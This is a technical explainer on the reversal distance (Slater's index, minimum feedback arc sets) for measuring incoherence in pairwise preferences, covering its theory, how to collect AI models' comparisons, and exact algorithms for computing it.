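# Distance to the nearest coherent ranking: measuring incoherence in AI models' pairwise preferences

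## What the reversal distance measures

The reversal distance measures how far a set of pairwise choices is from the nearest consistent ranking. A person or an AI model sees the options two at a time and picks one from each pair. Often no single list from best to worst fits every answer, because some of the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The reversal distance is the smallest number of answers one would have to reverse to make them all fit a single list. It is zero when the choices already form a ranking.

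Psychologists, statisticians, voting theorists and computer scientists have all studied this number, mostly under different names, some of which also refer to other quantities.

### Choices, arrows and cycles

The options can be anything a respondent can choose between, such as outcomes, answers to a question or names. The smallest interesting case has three options, with each pair shown once and no "equally good" answer allowed. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, count eight possible sets of answers, since each of the three pairs has two possible answers. In six of them, one option wins twice, another wins once and the last never wins, which gives a ranking. In the other two, each option wins once, so the answers form a cycle.

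Those two results show failures of transitivity, the condition that anyone who picks x over y and y over z also picks x over z. Decision theorists almost universally assume transitivity and generally treat it as a principle of rationality, as Maas and colleagues note, but people often violate it. Nurmi (2014), however, argues in *Are we done with preference rankings?* that intransitive preferences can have sensible grounds. So "incoherent" is best read narrowly here, as meaning only that no ranking fits the answers.

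The circles are easier to handle in a drawing that has one point per option and, for each recorded comparison, an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. This drawing is a comparison graph. If it has exactly one arrow between every two options, mathematicians call it a tournament, after round-robin tournaments, in which every player meets every other player once. A tournament with n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so 5 options need 10 comparisons and 100 options need 4,950. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, draws the arrows from loser to winner instead. This doesn't change any count, because flipping every arrow only reverses the direction of each circle.

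A cycle is a path of arrows that leads from an option back to itself. A cycle through three options is called a cyclic triad ("circular triad" in older texts). In a tournament, checking the triads is enough to detect any incoherence, because a tournament with a cycle always contains a cyclic triad. Suppose a cycle of four or more options starts x → y → z and eventually returns to x. Some arrow joins x and z. If it runs from z to x, then x, y and z form a cyclic triad. If it runs from x to z, skipping y leaves a shorter cycle, and the same argument applies to that one. The argument can fail when comparisons are missing. For example, if four options form a ring and neither diagonal is recorded, the graph has a cycle but no cyclic triad.

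### The definition, and an example

A coherent ranking is an order of all the options from best to worst, normally without ties. Given a tournament T and a ranking r, count the pairs on which the two disagree, meaning the arrows x → y for which r puts y above x. The reversal distance is the lowest count that any ranking achieves:

$$D(T) = \min_{r}\ \#\{(x,y) : x \to y \text{ in } T, \text{ and } r \text{ places } y \text{ above } x\}$$

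The sign # means "the number of", and the minimum is taken over all n! rankings of the n options. Counting agreements works equally well, because a ranking that agrees with as many comparisons as possible also leaves the fewest arrows to reverse. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) explains this equivalence.

With five options, A to E, there are ten comparisons. In this example, the respondent's choices follow alphabetical order (A over B, A over C, B over C and so on), except that E beats A. This creates three cyclic triads (A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E) and four longer loops, such as A → B → C → E → A. Here is how a few of the 120 possible rankings compare with these choices.

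| Ranking, best first | Choices it contradicts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | E over A | 1 |
| E, A, B, C, D | B over E, C over E, D over E | 3 |
| B, C, D, E, A | A over B, A over C, A over D | 3 |
| E, D, C, B, A | every choice except E over A | 9 |

The choices contain cycles, so no ranking agrees with all of them, and the distance is 1. The reversal share is the distance divided by the number of comparisons, here 1/10, or 10%.

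The first and last rows add up to ten because a ranking contradicts exactly the comparisons that its reverse agrees with. One of the two therefore contradicts at most half of the comparisons, so the distance never exceeds half their number. *On the minimum number of inversions to make a digraph $k$-(arc-)strong* (2023) uses this argument for directed graphs in general.

The calculation finds the nearest ranking without being given one. If the one exception had been B over A, the choices would have formed a coherent ranking (B, A, C, D, E) and the distance would have been zero. The distance does not depend on whether the answers are correct or match an order the experimenter had in mind.

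The distance does not always identify a faulty answer either. In the A-to-E example, E → A is the only arrow on all three cyclic triads, so no other single reversal produces a ranking, and alphabetical order is the one nearest ranking. A lone cyclic triad also has a distance of 1, but reversing any of its three arrows produces a ranking, so three rankings tie for nearest and nothing in the data favours one over the others.

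The main alternative measure of incoherence is the number of cyclic triads, which can differ greatly from the reversal distance. Extending the example to 100 options, with the last still beating the first, raises the number of cyclic triads from 3 to 98 but leaves the distance at 1.

For five options, one can try all 120 rankings. Long lists have too many rankings to try, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

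### Why deleting and reversing arrows come to the same thing

Computer scientists usually state the problem in terms of deletion. A feedback arc set is a set of arcs, their term for arrows, whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (Bessy, Fomin and colleagues, 2009) uses the deletion version, while *On the minimum number of inversions to make a digraph $k$-(arc-)strong* defines the same term by reversal. It isn't obvious that the two should match, because reversing an arrow might create new cycles, which deleting it can't do.

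For the smallest sets, deletion and reversal do match. Let F be a smallest set of arrows whose deletion leaves no cycle. The remaining arrows all point down some ranking r, which we can build by repeatedly removing an option that no other remaining option beats and placing it next in the ranking. A graph without cycles always has such an option. If an arrow in F also pointed down r, we could keep it without creating a cycle, so F would not be a smallest set. Every arrow in F therefore points up r, and reversing them all makes every arrow in the graph point down r, which rules out cycles.

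Conversely, if reversing a set of arrows leaves no cycle, deleting that set also leaves none, because the remaining arrows are part of the cycle-free graph that the reversal produces. So the smallest number of deletions equals the smallest number of reversals, and both equal the minimum over rankings in the formula. *Parameterizing edge modification problems above lower bounds* (2015) treats all this as a well-known observation.

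The proof needs only that no arrow in F is superfluous. Bessy and colleagues call such a set minimal and state the result for minimal sets. A minimal set need not be the smallest possible. In the A-to-E example, the smallest set is E → A alone, but A → B, A → C and A → D also form a minimal set. Deleting all three breaks every cycle, while keeping any one of them leaves a cycle. Reversing all three produces the ranking in the third row of the table.

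The claim is false without minimality. Deleting all three arrows of a cyclic triad removes the cycle, but reversing all three only makes it run the other way. Lampis states the equivalence too broadly, for every feedback arc set of a tournament, though the results there concern minimum sets. Minimality can matter in practice when someone takes a set of arrows from a fast approximate program and reverses them all without checking that each one is necessary.

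### Names for this number, and for its neighbours

The keywords of *An updated survey on the linear ordering problem* (2010) include "Slater's problem", "Kemeny's problem", "median order", "reversing set" and "feedback arc set". Most of these terms appear in writing about the reversal distance, but they are not all synonyms.

The reversal distance of a tournament is also called Slater's index, or Slater's i, and comes from Slater (1961), *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*. In this literature, a ranking that achieves the minimum is called a "nearest adjoining order". The set of arrows reversed to reach that ranking is called a "minimum feedback arc set", and its size equals the reversal distance.

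The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. For example, the distance between A, B, C, D, E and E, A, B, C, D is 4. A ranking is a tournament without cycles, so the same count can also compare a ranking with a tournament that has cycles. The count inside the formula above does this with the respondent's answers, and the reversal distance is the smallest such count over all rankings.

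Kemeny's distance, from work that the mathematician John Kemeny published in 1959, also compares two rankings, and it allows ties. Under his convention, each reversed pair counts twice, once as (x, y) and once as (y, x), and a pair tied in only one of the rankings counts once. On that scale, the A-to-E answers are at distance 2 from alphabetical order. Only the unit differs, but dividing that 2 by the 10 comparisons would give double the true share, so it is worth checking which convention a published figure follows.

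Kemeny's rule is a voting procedure that takes one ranking from each voter and returns a ranking that disagrees least, in total, with those rankings. Slater's rule starts from a single tournament, whose arrows in an election show which candidate beats which by majority, and returns a ranking that disagrees with the fewest arrows. Lampis describes Slater's rule as the special case of Kemeny's that keeps the winner of each head-to-head contest and ignores the margin.

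The margins can change the result. Suppose that an electorate's majorities form the A-to-E tournament, that E beats A by nine votes, and that every other pair is decided by one vote. Slater's rule still returns alphabetical order, since that overrides only one majority. Under Kemeny's rule, each overridden majority adds its margin to the disagreement that no ranking can avoid. Alphabetical order adds nine, while the ranking E, A, B, C, D overrides three majorities but adds only three. Kemeny's rule therefore puts E above A. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) observes that the two rules pick the same rankings if all the margins are equal. It also notes that definitions of Slater's rule differ on whether two options may tie.

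This version of the calculation gives the weighted distance, in which each reversed arrow adds a weight, such as its margin of votes, to the total. It also works outside elections, because repeated answers from one respondent can replace the votes.

*On the minimum number of inversions to make a digraph $k$-(arc-)strong* uses "inversion" to mean reversing every arrow within a chosen group of options at once, but elsewhere the word often means a single pair in the wrong order.

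### From paired comparisons to AI models

The method of paired comparison is much older than any of these measures. Slater traces its history in psychology to work by Witmer and Cohn published in 1894, and mentions a detailed description in Titchener's textbook of 1901. Students of animal behaviour came to tournaments separately. Gutev (2024), in *Extension of Hyperspace Selections*, recounts that Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe coined the term "pecking order" in 1921 while studying dominance among chickens and other birds, and that a flock's pecking order is rarely linear. In a linear order, the first hen pecks all the others, the second pecks all but the first, and so on.

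Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, proposed testing a respondent's consistency by counting the circular triads in their answers. Later researchers continued to use this idea. For example, *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* adapts the test to the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method from the 1970s in which people compare options in pairs on a numerical scale.

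Slater's index followed in 1961, two years after Kemeny's work. Slater, who was at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, wanted to know, among other things, whether a set of answers showed any order at all. He tested them against the hypothesis that each answer was in effect a fair coin toss, according to *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022), part of a recent line of work on whether a dataset supports a meaningful ranking.

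Voting theorists also use the index to choose a winner, with each arrow recording the majority preference between two options. These preferences can form cycles even when every voter has a complete and consistent ranking, which is the Condorcet paradox. The paradox cannot explain cycles in Slater's original setting, where one respondent answered once about each pair.

By the 1990s researchers were trying to repair circular answers as well as count them. Maas and colleagues developed their method for a medical analysis of treatments for cancer of the larynx, where doctors had to choose one treatment and could not do so from circular preferences. The method allows each pair to come up several times, commonly three or five with a single judge, and gives priority to choices that never varied. If those choices form a cycle, the method stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend re-examining the data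 or the assumption that a ranking exists.

The definitions stay the same when the judge is an AI model. An experimenter shows a language model (a program that produces text in reply to a prompt) two options, records which one it picks, and draws the same arrows. But the number of comparisons can be much larger. Maas and colleagues cite a 1981 algorithm as efficient for fewer than ten objects, and nine objects make only 36 pairs, which a patient person can judge in one sitting. A language model can judge thousands of pairs and then judge them all again, and its second set of answers may not match the first.

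## Collecting an AI model's comparisons and building the graph

If a language model answers the same questions differently when asked again, its answers don't define a single comparison graph. The experimenter has to choose how to ask, how often to ask, and how to turn partly conflicting answers into arrows. These choices can greatly change the reversal distance even when the model stays the same.

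Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used one of the more careful protocols. They tested seven models on four sets of 50 options: jokes, US cities, radioactive isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. For every pair, they worded the question four ways, presented the options in both orders, labelled the options with random letters, and asked each version repeatedly.

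### Wording, presentation order and labels

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how incoherent a model's preferences appear. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues found that the share of comparisons that no ranking could fit ranged from almost zero to a third across 50 paraphrases of one question about numbers. A distance measured with a single wording may therefore reflect the wording as much as the model, and the usual remedy is to ask the question in several wordings.

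Pooling answers across wordings can create incoherence that no single wording shows. Suppose one wording yields the ranking A, B, C, another yields B, C, A, and a third yields C, A, B. Each has a distance of zero, but two of the three put A over B, two put B over C, and two put C over A, so the majority answers form a cyclic triad. This is the Condorcet paradox with wordings in place of voters. Computing the distance for each wording as well as for the pool helps locate the conflict. If only the pool is incoherent, the conflict is between the wordings.

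Chawla and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with the wording and order held fixed. They still found more inconsistency than one noisy ranking could explain, in every combination of model and dataset. However, answers can fail their test without forming a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, the test requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

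The direction of the arrows also depends on whether a question asks for the better or the worse option. In the runaway-car questions, the model picks the person to sacrifice, so the arrows run from the sacrificed to the spared. This is fine if every question is asked the same way. If some ask "which is better?" and others ask "which is worse?", the arrows from one group must be reversed, and the model may not treat the two questions as opposites. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B both questions about pairs of summaries. Its two answers were consistent only 49% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would be.

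Some researchers use paraphrases to clean the data. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had one AI model judge 20 others' answers to paraphrased test questions, then threw out the graphs with the most short cycles. On average, this brought the final rankings closer to a public leaderboard. Anyone measuring incoherence should keep those graphs, since the cycles are what they want to measure.

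Presentation order can raise or lower the measured distance. If a model always picks the first option shown, and the experimenter works from a fixed list and always shows the earlier option first, every arrow runs down the list and the distance is zero. If the experimenter instead shuffles the order separately for each pair, the same habit produces random arrows and usually a large distance. Liu and colleagues' graph-building pseudocode has the fixed-list weakness because it presents each pair once, with the earlier option first, and records that option as preferred if the model is split exactly evenly. A nearest ranking that resembles the experimenter's list is a warning sign, and asking about every pair in both orders exposes the problem.

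Labels cause a similar problem. If the first option is always labelled "A" and the second "B", a bias towards the letter A looks the same as a bias towards the first position. If each option instead keeps the same letter throughout, the options with the favoured letter rise in the ranking, and swapping the order won't reveal the bias.

Random letters solve this, as long as the program draws new ones for each query. The pseudocode from Chawla and colleagues draws two letters once per pair and keeps them through all the wordings, orders and repeats. If the model favours a letter, that would push all of a pair's answers the same way, in a direction that varies at random from pair to pair, and this could create cycles that look stable. They did not test for label effects separately, which is easy to do by counting how often the model picks each letter.

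### Repeats and temperature

Repeating a question shows how consistent the model's answer is. A 10–0 split and a 6–4 split give the same majority arrow, but another round of questions might well reverse the 6–4 majority. Near-ties can create cycles by chance, so error rates estimated from repeats matter when judging whether a distance is large. If the distance changes noticeably between two halves of the data, there are too few repeats.

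How much the repeats vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, so repeats agree almost perfectly and ten provide little more information than one. If the answers are unanimous on every pair, even pairs that ought to be close, that may reflect this setting rather than strong preferences. A higher temperature makes the answers vary more, which usually raises the distance if every answer has its own arrow but leaves most majority arrows unchanged. Chawla and colleagues kept each model's default temperature. Defaults can differ, so differences between models' results may partly reflect their temperature settings.

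If the model replies with only a letter, its probabilities for the two letters are the values that many repeated queries would estimate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used these probabilities to combine the two presentation orders. Suppose a model gives X a 90% chance when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second. Picking the more likely answer in each order gives X one win and one loss. Averaging the two probabilities gives X 65%, so X wins.

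When Llama-3.1-8B had a tie option and reasoned before giving its verdict, averaging first raised its agreement with the response marked as better from 57% to 73% on RewardBench, a collection of paired responses. These figures measure accuracy, not whether the arrows recovered this way form fewer cycles.

Having a model reason before it answers can change the distance. Liu and colleagues drew random sets of five options and counted how many contained no cycle. When they asked models to reason step by step while comparing summaries, the proportion of sets without a cycle fell from 95% to 65% for Mistral-7B and from 93% to 79% for DeepSeek-chat-v2. They suspect that reasoning leads a model to apply different standards to different pairs. Both models are from 2023–24, before long reasoning became a standard part of training, so newer models may behave differently. Anyone publishing a distance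 should state whether the model reasoned first.

### Refusals, ties and missing pairs

Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, and sometimes reply that they are picking at random. Their program discards any reply that doesn't name one of the two labels. This is reasonable, but it could make the remaining answers look more coherent than a full set would, because refusals probably cluster on the pairs that are hardest for a model, and those may also be the pairs most likely to take part in cycles. Random picks count as answers and add conflict, so they make the model look less coherent. A list of the valid replies for each pair shows where answers are missing.

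An experimenter can also offer "equally good" as an answer. If a model is indifferent but has to choose, its arbitrary picks can produce order flips or cycles. However, allowing ties also lets a model avoid hard comparisons. If the experimenter drops tied pairs, a model that always answers "equally good" gets a perfect score of zero, so the experimenter should report the rate of ties along with the distance. Wang and colleagues found that a forced choice gave the best accuracy overall. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, accuracy was 74% with two possible answers, 73% with three and 70% with five. These results don't show that a forced choice also measures coherence best.

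For one of their two judges, Huang and colleagues settled disagreements between the presentation orders by asking that judge to score each answer directly and choosing the one with the higher score. Scores on one scale form a ranking, with ties where they are equal, so the arrows for these most doubtful pairs tend to agree with each other. This probably makes the judge look more coherent than its pairwise choices were.

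Leaving out a pair with no usable answer is safer than guessing. Removing an arrow lowers the distance by at most one and never raises it, because each ranking then contradicts either the same number of arrows as before or one fewer. So if a tournament is missing m arrows and the remaining graph has distance D, the full tournament's distance is between D and D + m.

The distance is a poor measure of incoherence when too many pairs are left uncompared. Suppose 200 options are arranged in a ring and each is compared only with its two neighbours. The 200 arrows form a cycle only if they all point the same way around the ring, and reversing any one of them breaks it. The distance is therefore 0 or 1 whatever the model answers. Blumer and colleagues used a ring like this in their main experiment, but they measured consistency on an older dataset that covered every pair.

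### Three graphs from the same answers

Suppose a model compares four options, A to D, in pairs and answers three times in each presentation order. That makes six answers for each of the six pairs, or 36 in all.

| Pair | Answers | Majority arrow | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 for A, 1 for B | A → B | 4 |
| B and C | 5 for B, 1 for C | B → C | 4 |
| A and C | 2 for A, 4 for C | C → A | 2 |
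| A and D | 6 for A, 0 for D | A → D | 6 |
| B and D | 5 for B, 1 for D | B → D | 4 |
| C and D | 4 for C, 2 for D | C → D | 2 |

The majority graph has one arrow per pair. It contains the cyclic triad A → B → C → A, and D loses to all three, so reversing one arrow is enough to make the ranking coherent. The reversal share is 1 out of 6, or 17%.

In the weighted graph, each majority arrow has a weight equal to its margin. The smallest change that breaks the triad is reversing C → A, which has a weight of 2. The margins add up to 22, so the weighted share is 2/22, or 9%.

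The per-answer graph has 36 arrows. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 9 of them, or 25%, and no ranking contradicts fewer.

The weighted and per-answer distances are closely related. Whichever way a ranking orders a pair, it contradicts at least the minority answers. If it goes against the majority, it also contradicts extra answers equal to the margin. Adding this up over all pairs gives

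$$D_{\text{answers}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\text{minority answers}) + D_{\text{margins}}$$

Here that is 7 + 2 = 9. The first term is the same for every ranking, so the two methods always give the same nearest rankings. The majority graph can give different ones. In this example, three rankings tie for nearest in the majority graph (A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; and C, A, B, D), while only A, B, C, D is nearest in the other two graphs.

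Near-ties also affect the three graphs differently. If two of the four answers for C over A had been for A over C instead, the majority distance would drop from 1 to 0 and the weighted distance from 2 to 0. The per-answer distance would fall only from 9 to 7, because seven minority answers would remain.

The right graph depends on the question. The majority graph shows whether the model's usual choices fit a ranking. The per-answer graph shows how often the best ranking would be wrong about a single answer, and the weighted graph counts close calls less. The shares 25%, 17% and 9% all come from the same 36 answers, so a share is hard to interpret without its counting method.

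### What order flips cost

A set of n options has N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the model compares each pair once in each presentation order, and the experimenter keeps both answers as separate arrows, the graph has 2N arrows.

An order flip gives two opposite arrows between the same two options. Every ranking contradicts exactly one of them. A pair without a flip gives two arrows in the same direction, so a ranking contradicts either both or neither. If f pairs flip, and S is the graph with one arrow for each remaining pair, the distance is

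$$D_{\text{both orders}} = f + 2D(S)$$

Dividing by 2N gives the reversal share. Flips alone contribute f/(2N), or half the flip rate, however well the other answers fit together.

A model that always picks the first option reverses its choice on every pair when the options are swapped, so it scores 50%, the highest share possible. Since none of its choices survive the swap, there are no cyclic triads among the surviving choices. But a program that searches the two-way graph for loops of three will still find them, because arrows run in both directions between every two options. Huang and colleagues have the same problem with tied verdicts, which they also draw as two opposite arrows, so they subtract the loops made entirely of ties.

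Models that behave very differently can get the same combined score. With six options, there are 15 pairs and 30 arrows, and the three invented models below all score 20%.

| Model | Pairs that flip | Distance among the other pairs | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to order only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Some of both | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Stable but cyclic | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The "sensitive to order only" model may just have trouble with the question format. The "stable but cyclic" model is much more interesting for studying preferences, because its answers don't fit a ranking even though they stay the same in both orders.

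It is therefore better to report the flip rate and the distance among the remaining pairs separately, along with the number of pairs that remain. That number matters because removing the flipped pairs can also remove cycles.

Liu and colleagues score cycles and sensitivity to presentation order separately, and the two scores can differ widely. When Mistral-7B compared summaries, 95% of the sampled sets of five had no cycle, but only 60% of its choices stayed the same when the presentation order was swapped. If both orders count as separate arrows, a 40% flip rate means a reversal share of at least 20%. If the 95% comes from a graph with only one presentation order, as in their pseudocode, some of that apparent consistency may be a preference for a position.

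### Rankings that allow ties

Asking about each pair equally often in both orders gives an even number of answers per pair, so the majority graph can contain exact ties. Work on tournaments usually avoids ties by assuming an odd number of voters. Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair (2026), in *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem*, call that assumption artificial and extend Slater's rule to graphs with ties. They apply the extended rule to university departments that hire each other's graduates, where hiring in both directions need not be a contradiction.

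One method represents a tie as two opposite arrows and finds the nearest ranking in which options may share a place. Two options can share a place only if the data contain a tie between them, and then both arrows stay. If the ranking puts one tied option above the other, one of the two arrows must be removed. Each ordinary arrow that points up the ranking also counts as one removal. The winners are the options in the top place, and on a graph without ties they are the same as the winners under Slater's rule.

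Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A strict ranking has to break both ties, so the distance is 2. If the ranking allows ties, A and B can share first place above C, which breaks only the tie between B and C and gives a distance of 1. No ranking with ties can reach 0 here, because keeping both ties would make A tie with C. Leaving out the tied pairs gives a distance of 0. Reports should therefore state their rule for ties alongside any distance they publish.

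Under this measure, the always-first model's distance falls from 50% of the arrows to zero, because each pair has two opposite arrows and all the options can share one place in the ranking. That is sensible if the flips come from indifference. But a model with mild preferences and a strong bias towards the option listed first would give the same answers. Telling the two apart requires repeated comparisons or answer probabilities.

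Another way to extend Slater's rule is to break the ties in every possible way and collect all the winners. Akbari and colleagues point out that q ties produce 2^q tournaments, each with its own hard problem to solve. Twenty ties give more than a million tournaments. But finding the lowest distance among them doesn't require listing them all. For any ranking, one can break every tie in its favour, so the lowest distance is the distance with the tied pairs left out.

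### How many queries it takes

With n options, two presentation orders and r repeats in each order, a full set of comparisons takes

$$2r \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = r\,n(n-1)$$

queries for one wording.

| Options | Pairs | Queries, r = 1 | Queries, r = 5 | Queries, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 150 | 300 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 12,250 | 24,500 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 39,800 | 199,000 | 398,000 |

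Each extra wording adds the same number of queries again. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, which brings the count for 50 options to 9,800 queries per repeat for each model and dataset.

Doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of queries, while doubling the repeats doubles it. With 24,500 queries, an experimenter can compare every pair among 50 options ten times in each order, or every pair among about 157 options once in each order. The larger set covers more of the model's preferences, but two answers per pair give little indication of which arrows would keep their direction if the comparisons were repeated.

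## Computing the exact distance

Once an experimenter has recorded the arrows, finding the reversal distance takes computing time but no more queries. The most direct method is to try every ranking, count the arrows each one contradicts, and keep the lowest count. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and a program that checks a million per second finishes in under four seconds. At that rate, 12 options take eight minutes, 15 take about two weeks, and 20 take about 77,000 years.

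Trying every ranking is still a good way to test a faster program on small cases. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) checked a shortcut for one weighted version of the problem by listing every possible order in 419 cases of three to nine items. The general problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method is very slow on some graphs, but several can handle far more than ten options.

### Splitting the graph into groups

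Two options are mutually reachable if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. This relation sorts the options into groups called strongly connected components. An option that lies on no cycle forms a group by itself.

In a tournament, all the arrows between two groups point the same way. If some pointed each way, the arrows would lead from either group to the other, and the two would be a single group. The groups can therefore be ranked from top to bottom, with every option in a higher group beating every option in a lower one.

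The distance of the whole graph is the sum of the groups' distances. Any ranking of all the options also ranks the options within each group, so it contradicts at least as many arrows in each group as that group's distance. The total is therefore at least the sum. A ranking that places the groups in their natural order, and orders each group by its own best ranking, reaches the sum exactly because it contradicts no arrows between groups. If ten options split into two groups of five, there are only 2 × 120 = 240 rankings to try.

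For a tournament, the number of wins is enough to find the groups. Sort the n options by wins and add up the wins of the top k. If these k options beat all the others, the total is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k(n-k),$$

and otherwise it is lower. A group ends wherever the running total reaches this value. In the earlier example, where the choices follow alphabetical order except that E beats A, the running totals are 3, 6, 8 and 9, while the required totals are 4, 7, 9 and 10. Each is one short, so all five options form one group.

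That example also shows the weakness of splitting. A single arrow from the bottom of the list to the top joins all the options into one group, even if there are 100 of them. Noise has the same effect. If ten options are compared by coin toss, they form a single group about 96% of the time.

Real data can be easier to handle. *PACE Solver Description* (2024) describes a program for drawing two-row networks with as few crossing lines as possible, which amounts to finding a best ranking from weighted pairs. Of 100 public test cases, 51 split into between 2 and 154 parts. Davenport and Kalagnanam (2004), in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, repeat the splitting during the search, because settling the order of a pair may break up a group.

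### A table of subsets

If option v comes last in a set S, the ranking contradicts every arrow from v to the rest of S. Which arrows it contradicts depends on which options are above v but not on their order, so a program can solve each subset once and reuse the answer.

Let f(S) be the reversal distance of the options in S alone. For the empty set it is zero, and for any other set

$$f(S) = \min_{v \in S}\big[\, f(S \setminus \{v\}) + \#\{u \in S : v \to u\}\,\big],$$

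where S \ {v} means S without v. The program tries each option in last place, adds the arrows this contradicts to the distance of the remaining options, and keeps the lowest total. It starts with the smallest subsets, so the values it needs are always in the table already. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming.

To work through an example by hand, suppose options 0 to 4 are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, so 0 beats 1 and 2, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4 and 0, and 4 beats 0 and 1. Sets of one or two options have distance 0. A set of three has distance 1 if it is a cyclic triad and 0 otherwise. The calculation for the set {1, 2, 3, 4} is as follows.

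| Last option | Distance of the other three | Arrows from the last option to them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 (to 2 and 3) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 (to 3 and 4) | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (to 4) | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 (to 1) | 1 |

The distance of this set is therefore 1. The other sets of four are rotations of this one, so their distances are also 1. In the full set, every option beats two others, so the total is 1 + 2 = 3 whichever option comes last. The distance is therefore 3, and the reversal share is 3/10, or 30%.

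Tracing the choices backwards gives a nearest ranking. With 4 last, the best option for fourth place is 3, which leaves 0, 1, 2 and gives the ranking 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Starting with a different last option gives a different rotation of this list, so five rankings tie for nearest.

With n options there are 2ⁿ subsets, and the program makes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons between possible last options.

| Options | Rankings | Subsets | Steps in the subset method |
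|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 | about 10 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | about 1.1 billion | about 16 billion |

The distance never exceeds half the comparisons, which is 95 for 20 options and 217 for 30, so one byte per subset is enough. The table then takes about one megabyte for 20 options and one gigabyte for 30. A weighted distance may need eight bytes per subset, or about eight gigabytes for 30 options.

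Liu, Chen and Yan ran a weighted version on a single processor thread. It took 57 microseconds for six items and 0.44 seconds for 18. If the time keeps growing in proportion to n × 2ⁿ, the program would take about two seconds for 20 items, 50 minutes for 30 and almost seven weeks for 40. Forty items would also require at least a terabyte of memory.

These estimates fit earlier experience. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) reports optimal solutions for real-world problems with up to 30 candidates, mainly from sports competitions and combined web searches. The number of votes made no noticeable difference to the running time in its experiments. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) reports that the method was not run on 50 or 100 options because of memory limits.

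### The integer programme

For larger groups, the usual approach is to describe a ranking by a set of yes-or-no variables and give the problem to a general-purpose solver. For each ordered pair of options, let x_ij be 1 if the ranking puts i above j and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i \to j} x_{ji}$$

subject to

$$x_{ij} + x_{ji} = 1, \qquad x_{ij} + x_{jk} + x_{ki} \le 2, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

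The sum counts the arrows that the ranking contradicts. A weighted distance multiplies each term by the weight of its arrow. The equation puts exactly one option of each pair above the other. The inequality rules out cyclic triads when applied in both directions around every three options.

Longer cycles don't need constraints of their own, because the equation makes the variables describe a tournament, and any tournament with a cycle contains a cyclic triad. Ruling out cyclic triads therefore rules out every cycle, so every permitted set of values is a ranking. Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, write the inequality as "at least 1" instead of "at most 2". The two forms are equivalent because the sums in the two directions around a triple always add up to 3.

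Solvers usually begin with the linear relaxation, an easier problem in which each variable can take any value from 0 to 1. Every ranking is still allowed, along with many fractional solutions, so the minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. An unweighted distance is a whole number, so a bound of 41.2 means the distance is at least 42. If every variable comes out as 0 or 1, the solution is a ranking and the bound is the exact distance.

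If some values are fractional, the solver branches. It picks a fractional variable, solves the problem once with that variable set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and repeats this inside each branch. It can drop a branch once the lower bound there reaches the count of the best ranking found so far. A good heuristic ranking at the start provides an upper bound that lets the solver drop branches earlier, which saves a lot of searching.

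The relaxation's lower bound never exceeds a third of the comparisons, so it can be far below the true distance when the data are very incoherent. Suppose x_ij is 2/3 and x_ji is 1/3 whenever i beats j. Around a cyclic triad the values add up to 2 in one direction and 1 in the other, and around any other triple they add up to 5/3 and 4/3, so every constraint holds. Each arrow adds 1/3 to the objective, so the relaxation's minimum is at most a third of the number of comparisons. If the true distance is 40% of the comparisons, the solver has to close a gap of more than six percentage points by branching or by adding further constraints. For large sets of coin-toss answers the true distance approaches 50%, and the gap is much wider.

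The other difficulty is the number of constraints. There are two for every set of three options, which makes 39,200 for 50 options and more than 2.6 million for 200. *Implementing Recommendation Algorithms in a Large-Scale Biomedical Science Knowledge Base* (2017) describes even the relaxation as requiring too much computation to be practical for this reason.

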